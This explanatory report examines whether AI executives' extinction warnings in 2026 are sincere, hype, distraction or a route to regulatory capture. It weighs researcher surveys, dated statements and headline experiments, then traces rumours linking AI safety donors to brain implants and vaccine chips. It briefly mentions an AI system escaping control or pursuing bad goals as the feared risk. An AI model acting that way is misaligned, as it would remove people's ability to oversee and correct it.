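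Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He defends this funding on the grounds that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. That justifies philanthropy, but it doesn't explain why so much of it should come from one source. Besides money, a shared subculture can narrow the field. Campos and Schiff cite the complaint that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and trace it partly to the rationalists, a subculture that formed around MIRI, Yudkowsky's writings and the shared blog LessWrong.

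The donors are becoming somewhat more varied. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that more than $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from people other than her and her husband. If the bulletin's forecasts for 2026 hold, Coefficient's share of AI safety funding will fall to a little over half. But one of the largest new donors is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a big stake in OpenAI and may give $250 million, and Smith expects much more money to come from Anthropic's founders and staff once its shares trade publicly. TNW, a technology news site, observed that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is turning into "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Even so, a researcher who wants to argue that Anthropic should stop may soon find that many potential funders own shares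 in the company.

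## Dated statements and the claim that AI companies stage the warnings

By September 2026, some of the people selling AI were also warning about it. Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX had all urged a slowdown, saying that AI might become too powerful too soon. It is natural to ask what executives gain by saying their own product could end humanity.

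Critics have suggested that the warnings advertise AI products, distract from harms AI is already causing, or help AI companies win rules that shut out rivals. These ideas all predate 2026. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts how researchers reacted to two open letters about AI risk in 2023. Meredith Whittaker pointed out that some of the leading signatories ran AI companies and could have paused the work themselves. Joanna Bryson called the letter from the Center for AI Safety "openly regulatory interference". An editorial in *Nature* reported that many AI ethicists feared the doomsday talk was helping technology firms and weakening efforts to regulate them.

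### Who made the charge in autumn 2026

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the warnings advertise AI's makers rather than their product. He says Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that the danger of AI serves as proof of their genius. But he thinks they "now seem to believe this myth themselves", so he is not accusing them of pretending.

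In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Talking Points Memo editor Josh Marshall finds it bizarre that the same industry calls its product essential and inevitable and also says it may exterminate everyone within a few years. He observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) are common both among the people building AI and among those raising the alarm. That overlap is in plain view, although the headline suggests that someone is secretly directing the warnings.

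The distraction version appeared in The Intercept on 14 September, in Lennard's (2026) *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard briefly wonders whether the warnings are hype to attract investment, but argues that whatever the executives' motives, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with data centres and AI weapons. This criticism of incentives would stand even if every executive were sincere. Wallens comes much closer to alleging a plot, since she accuses the industrialists in her title of concealing their true aims. Her evidence is a set of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, which their followers promote in books and public talks. She also allows that the motives of individual whistleblowers may vary.

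Duncan and Matthew Petti both made the capture charge, but only Duncan alleged intent. In *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026), Duncan, a software engineer, describes "a handful of companies using the fear to lock everyone else out". In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Petti contends that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands, which could happen without anyone intending it. Reason is a libertarian magazine and tends to oppose regulation in other industries too.

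### Whether researchers outside the companies are worried

Alexander answered all three versions on 15 October. His first argument is that AI experts without ties to big companies are just as worried as those with them, which would be odd if the companies had invented the worry. He relies mainly on the 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

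Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, explains its design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 round as an example. Her team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people, and offered to pay them for taking part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those contacted replied, a total of 2,778 people. The team randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

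Because the response rate was so low, worried researchers could have been overrepresented among those who replied. In the worst case, where nobody who ignored the invitation shares the worry, the half of respondents who gave 5% or more would make up only about 7% of the researchers invited. Grace has good evidence that the bias is much smaller. Respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had no obvious reason to seek out the survey, yet their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Grace has a stake in the question because AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and she concedes that safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part.

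Grace also names weaknesses in the survey. Researchers' predictions change with the wording of the question and are often inconsistent. The extinction question also covers permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so "5% chance of extinction" overstates what respondents said. In a study by other researchers, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". She doubts that this effect would hold up widely. Even so, the survey is better evidence that researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

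*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from University College London's Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" and that existential risk did not dominate their answers. This appears to be the survey for which Grace reports a response rate of 4%. Its result is compatible with the previous finding, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about misinformation.

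Alexander claims that outsiders are *just as* worried, which is stronger than saying that many of them are worried. Grace reports that the medians for industry and academia were both at least 5%, but they could still differ above that level. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests that the two groups do differ on one important point. The paper is based on interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively, an expectation behind many of the gravest warnings. But 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, so at least some of the academics must have been concerned about it.

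Experts' familiarity with the subject may matter more than who employs them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation doesn't show whether people worry once they understand the arguments, as an advocate would probably say, or whether people who already worry are more likely to read them, as a sceptic would probably say. The result also seems at odds with Grace's finding about people who had hardly thought about the subject, though she asked how much they had thought about it, not what they knew.

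Even so, surveys of researchers are evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the fear. In Grace's 2016 survey, when OpenAI was about a year old at most and Anthropic did not exist, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Measuring the Machine* cites a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, in which 36% thought an AI catastrophe on the level of nuclear war was plausible. Concern has apparently grown since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A critic could reply that academics also benefit when their field looks important. That is true, but it would explain the fear by a bias that thousands of people could share without coordinating, rather than by a scheme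 among a few companies.

Alexander also points to people who gave something up to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions at Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, resigned from Google in 2023 to talk about the danger. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, which has been true only since he resigned. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. The sacrifices are good evidence that the people who left meant what they said, but they are weak evidence about the executives who stayed.

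### What Amodei said before he had a company

The best evidence about the executives is older. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concerned about AI, and MIRI published a 62-page record of the discussion. According to Alexander, Amodei was already talking about superintelligence destroying humanity, though he had no job in the technology industry at the time. OpenAI was founded two years later and Anthropic more than seven years later.

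In July 2017, Amodei, by then at OpenAI, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he mainly worked on safety, on a team that so far included only himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead, and he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley outlined a coalition of AI laboratories that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. He later told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

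Altman also wrote on his blog in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI launched, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

These dates refute the claim that Amodei and Altman invented their fear to sell a product, because they had no product at the time. It is much harder to say what the dates show about the present. Someone who sincerely held a belief in 2013 could find in 2026 that it is also good for business, and so repeat it more often or to different audiences than he otherwise would. Hedley's story shows commercial and safety motives competing inside one company, and Alexander writes that the commercial side usually won.

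Suppose a hundred people want to found AI companies, and investors prefer those who describe the technology as world-changing and terrifying because that makes the potential payoff sound enormous. The founders who get funded will all be sincere, and their early statements will prove it, but their warnings will still work as advertising. Dated statements can rule out the claim that somebody scripted the founders' warnings, but not this selection problem, which also came up with donors.

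Lennard also finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) records that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already favoured a slower pace in January, at the 2026 World Economic Forum, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for ways to slow AI development deliberately. Coxon's resignation is a simpler explanation of why so many executives spoke in the same week of September. Opposition to data centres didn't begin in September either, so the timing is weak evidence for both sides.

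### Whether the plot would pay

Alexander's third argument is that such corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give one reason in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which is that a company that deliberately frightens people about future AI is likely to get more regulation now. They also note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

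A few days of share prices don't measure the effect of the warnings over ten years. A warning might also lose a company money with the public but make it money elsewhere, for example by attracting researchers who would only work for a company that takes the danger seriously. The business argument is therefore strongest against the crude version of the claim, in which executives frighten everyone to lift the share price, and much weaker against a milder version, in which a company earns a reputation as the responsible one. Businesses also carry out very stupid plans fairly often, so the stupidity of a plan is only modest evidence that nobody tried it.

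Wallens reasonably asks why these companies don't shut their systems down if extinction is close. *Pacing the Frontier* gives the usual answer, that any company or country that slows down alone loses out to its competitors. That answer is coherent, but a company with no intention of stopping would give it too. The only way to tell whether a company means it is to see what it does when someone proposes a rule that would also bind its competitors.

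### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction charge in January 2025. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the authors are not neutral. But they set out the argument carefully enough for a reader to check their verdict. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

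- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
- AI companies frame the discussion around future risks;
- politicians concentrate their bills on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows logically, so the argument succeeds if its premises are true. For each effect, the authors ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

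Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The authors think ChatGPT explains this better than staged warnings do, because it attracted both the money and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

On the second effect, the authors accept that executives are prominent but attribute this to the power and money the executives already had. Academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. The authors grant that executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but say companies in every industry do this.

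The paper found little evidence that companies steered discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. The paper interprets this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. The allegation would equally fit a company that talks freely about distant dangers but keeps quiet about specific ones, which is close to what the critics suspect. This part of the analysis is also dated, because since September 2026 it has been hard to deny that company leaders talk about future risks.

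Their evidence on politicians is stronger. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and concern about one risk can increase concern about others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might spend the budget on cleaning training data, which might do nothing to stop a system from escaping control. They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported".

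That verdict is fair for the argument as they set it out, but they made the argument easier to refute by requiring all four effects, when a critic needs to show only one. If legislators spent even one committee session on rogue AI that they would otherwise have spent on deepfakes, there was some distraction, and the dispute is then about how much. Nick Clegg, like the critics, argued that current problems with AI deserved full attention. He was then president of global affairs at Meta, one of the biggest AI companies, so his position fits poorly with the claim that these companies use extinction to change the subject.

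### Three experiments with headlines

The distraction charge includes the testable claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

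The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated statements about different outcomes of AI.

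Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected concern about present harms, compared with the control group. The last column is the p-value after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance only when this value is below 0.05.

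| Experiment | What participants rated about present harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
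| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates go against the distraction charge, though only one of those six is clearly different from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in how serious people thought present harms would be, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so its results can't show whether the British half of the second experiment's sample had produced the fall.

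In the third experiment, participants in every group also rated present harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. This was true even of participants who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about one risk makes people less concerned about another. It doesn't test the version that worries Lennard, which is about what governments and companies do. Participants could rate every risk as high, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Participants also read the headlines only once, and years of such coverage might affect them differently. Testing the claim about governments would require counting bills, hearings and column inches before and after waves of warnings.

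### Who would pay for the rules

Capture needs a separate test, because even a sincere warning could produce a rule that protects big companies. Suppose a law requires a safety audit costing $2 million. A company with billions in revenue could easily pay for it, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank may close. Requiring a licence to build AI would have a similar effect. A duty to control how customers use a model would most burden developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since they can't take back a copy. If the companies want capture, they should support rules like these and resist rules that burden themselves.

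The critics have good evidence from May 2023, when Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Deborah Raji's objection to licensing, that only a few large firms could cope with it, applies well to that proposal. The record since then supports the critics much less clearly.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Because the law places little or no burden on small rivals, Anthropic's support is poor evidence of regulatory capture. It is also fairly weak evidence of good motives, because Anthropic already published much of what the law requires.

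In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Its president, Brockman, later backed the $100 million political fund that supports AI-friendly candidates. Both were trying to shape the rules in their industry's favour, and critics are right to watch them closely. But they wanted fewer rules, which are harder to get when the public is frightened of extinction. Anyone who claims that the AI companies together use fear to obtain regulation has to explain why some of their leaders spend so much to prevent it.

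The slowdown proposals of 2026 are harder to judge because their effects depend on details that nobody has settled. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask for licences. Its signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller competitor. If a future agreement slowed only the most advanced companies, it would hurt them by letting the others catch up. If it stopped every company at the same level of capability, it would benefit the leaders, whatever their reasons for supporting it, because they would keep their customers and no newcomer could overtake them.

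Some advocates openly want certain companies to stay ahead. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, he wants companies that take alignment seriously to have as large a lead as possible, so that they can use the extra time for safety research before releasing superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin, whose cryptocurrency made the Future of Life Institute rich, objects to this fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says that in practice it is "basically the exact same thing" as an openly domineering plan for American companies to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI quickly so that others don't get there first.

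Since he was a teenager, Buterin has considered Alexander a hero, and he accepts that Alexander is trying to do the right thing. But if Buterin is right about the fallback, a company that believes it must win for everyone's sake will ask a government for much the same favours as one that only wants to win.

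## Brain implants: the real links and the rumours

Elon Musk has funded AI safety research and also owns a company that puts chips in people's brains, so a story connecting the two has some basis in fact. The research funding came first. In January 2015, after a conference FLI held in Puerto Rico, he announced a $10 million donation to the institute. In the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk explains that leading researchers had called AI safety important and that he agreed. FLI then invited researchers to apply for the money, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that Musk and Open Philanthropy together funded a £1 million award to two institutes that study existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who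 founded the Oxford institute, had influenced Musk's views on superintelligent machines, according to Fortune (2020).

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 and sat on its board until February 2018. In March 2023 he signed the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thirteen days before the letter's date, he had registered a new AI company, X.AI, in Nevada. This was a clear conflict of interest, because a company starting from nothing could have kept working while OpenAI paused. Reuters reported that month, citing the European Union's transparency register, that Musk's foundation was FLI's main funder. But more than 31,000 other people signed the letter, and very few of them can have owned an AI company.

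The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Musk's early money as seed funding and names Vitalik Buterin as the largest donor by far. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI. As written, the rule covers companies but not their owners' private wealth. Still, FLI spent $46 million in 2025, more than four times what Musk promised in 2015, so it is not running on his old gift.

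### Neuralink as an answer to AI

Musk, who warns about AI, founded Neuralink with a group of scientists in 2016. In June of that year he told the Code Conference, a technology event in California, that people risked becoming something like house cats to a far more intelligent AI. He suggested that a mesh of electrodes in the brain might prevent this. When he presented Neuralink's device in July 2019, he said its long-term purpose was "symbiosis with artificial intelligence".

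He reasons that people take in information quickly through their eyes but give it out slowly, by speaking or typing. He thinks an AI would leave them behind, and that a direct connection would let them keep up. The Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while a person's thoughts and actions run at about 10. If they are right, the bottleneck is inside the brain, and a faster connection would do little about it. Even a fast connection would leave a safety problem, because connecting a brain to an AI with bad goals does nothing to improve those goals.

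Bostrom was sceptical too. His *Superintelligence* (2014), part of the founding literature of AI safety, probably did more than any other book to spread the fear of superhuman AI, and Musk recommended it to his followers that August. Bostrom argues in it that healthy people are unlikely to adopt brain implants widely any time soon, because surgery is risky and a device outside the skull offers most of the same benefits.

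Musk's position has shifted over time. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Musk called the danger of AI "very significant" on a podcast in September 2026. Three weeks later Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

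Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took the post to mean that machines should replace humanity. The post doesn't quite say this, but its bootloader metaphor suggests it, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main system is running. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying. Geoffrey Miller, the Humans First member who had defended that group against Sacks, wrote that Musk's mask had come off. Such criticism would be surprising if Musk secretly controlled the people who warn about AI.

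### Altman, Buterin and merging with machines

Sam Altman has also written in favour of merging people with machines. In *The Merge*, a blog post of December 2017, he guessed that humanity would either give rise to digital intelligence and then fade away, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he had paid $10,000 to join the waiting list at Nectome, a start-up that wanted to preserve brains for possible future uploading. In January 2026 he and several partners launched Merge Labs, with OpenAI as its largest investor. The company works on brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue, so its product, if it works, may not be a chip.

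Altman has warned about AI, but he runs an AI company and isn't part of the campaign to stop such companies. Buterin fits the conspiracy theory better, because his gift made FLI rich. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI, and that people using tools with their hands won't be able to compete with it. He concluded that humans and computers would have to cooperate much more closely, and named brain-computer interfaces as a natural first step.

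Buterin's argument is the best documentary link between a major AI safety donor and brain interfaces, and it would support the theory far better than anything in the Natural News summaries. But he published it under his own name, two years after his gift. FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and he has since criticised its campaigns. The pause letter also counts against the theory, since it asks whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

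### Transhumanist roots

Some early AI safety figures were transhumanists. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 with the philosopher David Pearce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a teenager in the 1990s, joined the mailing list of the Extropians, a Californian group that looked forward to technology overcoming ageing and death. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) argues that the usual history of effective altruism leaves out the movement's roots in AI circles. That history starts with Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty and the Oxford philosophers who named the movement in 2011, but Crary points out that Yudkowsky had posted about "effective altruism" in 2007.

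Aaron Rabinowitz, a philosopher who admits some sympathy for transhumanism, writes in The Skeptic's *Fears of creeping transhumanism give space for overt conspiracism* (2022) that transhumanists helped to popularise the singularity, the idea of a turning point at which technology overtakes people or merges with them. They also tried to draw attention to the danger of a runaway superintelligence. Hopes and fears about advanced technology therefore developed in the same small communities, often in the same people.

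Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven related beliefs that starts with transhumanism and ends with longtermism. Wallens is among the critics who use the term. heise online's *The grand plan* similarly treats Musk's Neuralink and AI work as expressions of an ideology, but notes that not everyone agrees. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complains that politicians and journalists now treat many of the movement's conclusions as settled fact while nobody mentions its odder tenets.

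Maréchal has a point that legislators who hear a forecast about superintelligence should know where it came from. But a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, and believing in human enhancement is very different from wanting to impose it. The *Transhumanist Declaration*, which Bostrom helped to write, favours giving individuals "wide personal choice over how they enable their lives". The documents don't support the conspiracy theorists' claim that enhancement would be forced on people.

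Some advocates do want to make people more intelligent. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the race for superintelligence. They suggest that humanity could use the time to make people smarter, and that those people might solve the alignment problem. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), by former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, compares ways of doing this. He considers brain-computer interfaces but prefers genetic methods, such as selecting or editing embryos.

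Many readers will find that more alarming than a brain implant. Eurozine's *Dangerous dreams* summarises a critic who thinks longtermists' links to transhumanism and their "obsession with IQ and intelligence" hint at eugenics. This is a serious moral objection to a published proposal, and people can debate it openly.

### What an implant can do

In recent trials, paralysed people have used brain implants to move a cursor, type and play chess. In a 2024 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Card and colleagues turned one man's attempted speech into text with 97.5% accuracy. In *Cell* in 2025, Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. These systems need surgery and a cooperative user to train them, and none can read a person's thoughts at will or put a belief into someone's head.

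Some implants do act on the brain. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, sends electrical pulses to the brain through electrodes and can change a patient's mood as a side effect. Doctors have to take that seriously, but it is very different from choosing the patient's opinions. Privacy is a reasonable concern, and a more immediate one than mind control. Kunz and colleagues found that a decoder could sometimes pick up inner speech that the person hadn't meant to share, and they tested a mental password that kept the decoder locked.

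Neuralink has put its device in 21 people, by Komando's count. Musk said publicly that more than 1,000 further implants were "feasible" in 2026, but his forecasts have a poor record. In 2019 he hoped to implant a device in a human by the end of 2020, but the first operation took place in January 2024. A rival company, Synchron, threads its device into the brain through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* lists accusations that Neuralink skirted regulations, misled investors and put speed before safety. Regulators can investigate those accusations, none of which involves a plot to control minds.

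### Gates and the vaccine chip

The older rumour about Bill Gates began with a real remark. On 18 March 2020, he predicted in a Reddit Q&A about the coronavirus that people would eventually have digital certificates showing whether they had recovered, been tested or received a vaccine. The website Biohackinfo then ran an article claiming that he would use microchip implants to fight the virus, although he hadn't mentioned implants.

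The article connected his remark with a study that the Gates Foundation had helped to fund. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed a dye that health workers could inject along with a vaccine. It left an invisible pattern under the skin that an adapted smartphone camera could read in near-infrared light. The pattern would serve as a child's vaccination record in places without reliable paperwork. Kevin McHugh, one of the researchers, told Reuters for a fact-check that month that the dye was not a microchip. It has no battery or transmitter, so it can't transmit anyone's location. The BBC also investigated the claim and found no evidence for it.

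Many people believed it anyway. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo News in May 2020, 28% of Americans said it was true that Gates wanted to use vaccines to implant microchips in people. The figure was 44% among Republicans and 19% among Democrats. In a July 2021 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov asked instead whether the US government was using the Covid-19 vaccine to microchip the population. Five per cent thought this was definitely true and another 15% thought it was probably true.

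The two results don't show that belief fell, because the second question named the government instead of Gates. They may also overstate firm belief, since a person who dislikes Gates might agree with almost any accusation against him. Even so, a fifth of respondents said the claim was at least probably true, which is too many to call it fringe. Neither question mentioned AI, so the polls don't measure how many people think AI safety advocates want to implant chips.

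Gates has invested in brain implants through his firm Gates Frontier, which joined a $75 million funding round for Synchron in December 2022. That was more than two years after the vaccine rumour started, and Synchron's device is for people with paralysis and requires an operation, so it couldn't be injected with a vaccine. Conspiracy theorists are still likely to cite the investment, and a fact-check that claimed Gates had nothing to do with brain chips would now be wrong.

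### Harari's "hackable animals"

The historian Yuval Noah Harari became part of these stories because of a speech at the World Economic Forum, which brings political and business leaders together each year in Davos, Switzerland. In January 2020 he told the audience that people were no longer "mysterious souls" but "hackable animals". He offered a formula:

$$B\times C\times D=AHH$$

$B$ stands for biological knowledge, $C$ for computing power and $D$ for data. $AHH$ is the ability to hack humans, by which Harari meant knowing people better than they know themselves, and so being able to predict and manipulate them. The multiplication is informal, but it means that all three are necessary, because if any of them is zero, so is the result. An implant could supply some of the data, and so could a phone or a fitness watch.

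Harari was warning that governments and companies might gain this power. The forum published the speech under a headline that called it a "blistering warning". Clips that leave out the rest of the speech make it look as if he was announcing what the people at Davos intended to do.

The forum had given suspicious viewers other material. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, said on Swiss television in January 2016 that people might have chips implanted in their skin or brains within about ten years. This was a prediction, and a poor one, but viewers who already distrusted him could easily mistake it for a planned schedule. In June 2020 the forum launched a recovery plan called the Great Reset, a name that could also arouse suspicion.

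Harari has a real connection with AI safety because he signed the pause letter. A press release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency, lists him and Musk among the letter's main signatories. His signature fits the worry he had already expressed at Davos about powerful people using AI against everyone else.

Conspiracy theories had also combined fears about chips and AI before 2023. Rabinowitz describes Alex Jones, the American conspiracy broadcaster, as promoting theories about transhumanism that ranged from vaccine microchips to domination by a superintelligent AI. He adds that such theories often cast George Soros as the villain and have antisemitic roots. Jones presents superintelligence as part of the threat, though, so a listener who believed him would have a reason to want AI stopped and might side with AI safety advocates.

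### What the 2026 articles allege

On 28 August 2026, Natural News brought Gates into the argument over AI safety by publishing Maria Zeee's claim that the warnings are a cover for surveillance and for restricting the public's access. Gates had recently written a long post about superhuman AI, and Natural News asked in its headline why he and "the Tech Elite" were "Suddenly 'Concerned'". The article's tags include "depopulation", "population control" and "globalist elites", all familiar from the vaccine stories. Neither the tags nor the summary mentions implants.

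The word "suddenly" is wrong, because Gates wrote on Reddit in January 2015 that he was in the camp worried about superintelligence and that he agreed with Musk about it. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, as *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) notes. Other critics of his writing on AI did not allege a conspiracy. *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), by the hosts of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, mocked his post as terrible prose. *Too little, too late*, a press release for the Christian broadcaster Alex McFarland, objected that Gates had claimed to be the first to warn the public and had missed the deeper danger of people making a god in their own image.

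Mike Adams's article of 15 September, also in Natural News, accuses METR and Anthropic of wanting to "Gatekeep Your Mind". Judging by the titles of his broadcasts that week, he seems to mean that whoever decides which AI people may use also decides what they can find out. One title refers to an alleged plot to criminalise open-source AI (models that anyone may download and run) and grant the technology giants a "Protected AI Cartel".

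The page with Zeee's claims also promoted a course on surviving "mRNA Vaccine Shedding". A visitor could see vaccine fears next to an attack on AI warnings, and might well connect the two on their own.

Other writers use the language of mind control in much the same way. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* argues that safety filters stop chatbots from questioning progressive opinions on subjects such as climate change or voter identification. Companies do choose what their chatbots will refuse, and people can test those refusals by typing in requests. But the word "safety" covers both a company's rules on political topics and METR's tests for dangerous abilities, which are different activities.

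The full headline of The New American's *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (2026) gives "a Scheme for Control" as the other possibility. Foundation for Freedom Online fears control in the form of censorship. Johnston's summary of the charges made during that autumn's backlash includes globalist or left-wing agendas, company power and a "psyop", but not implants.

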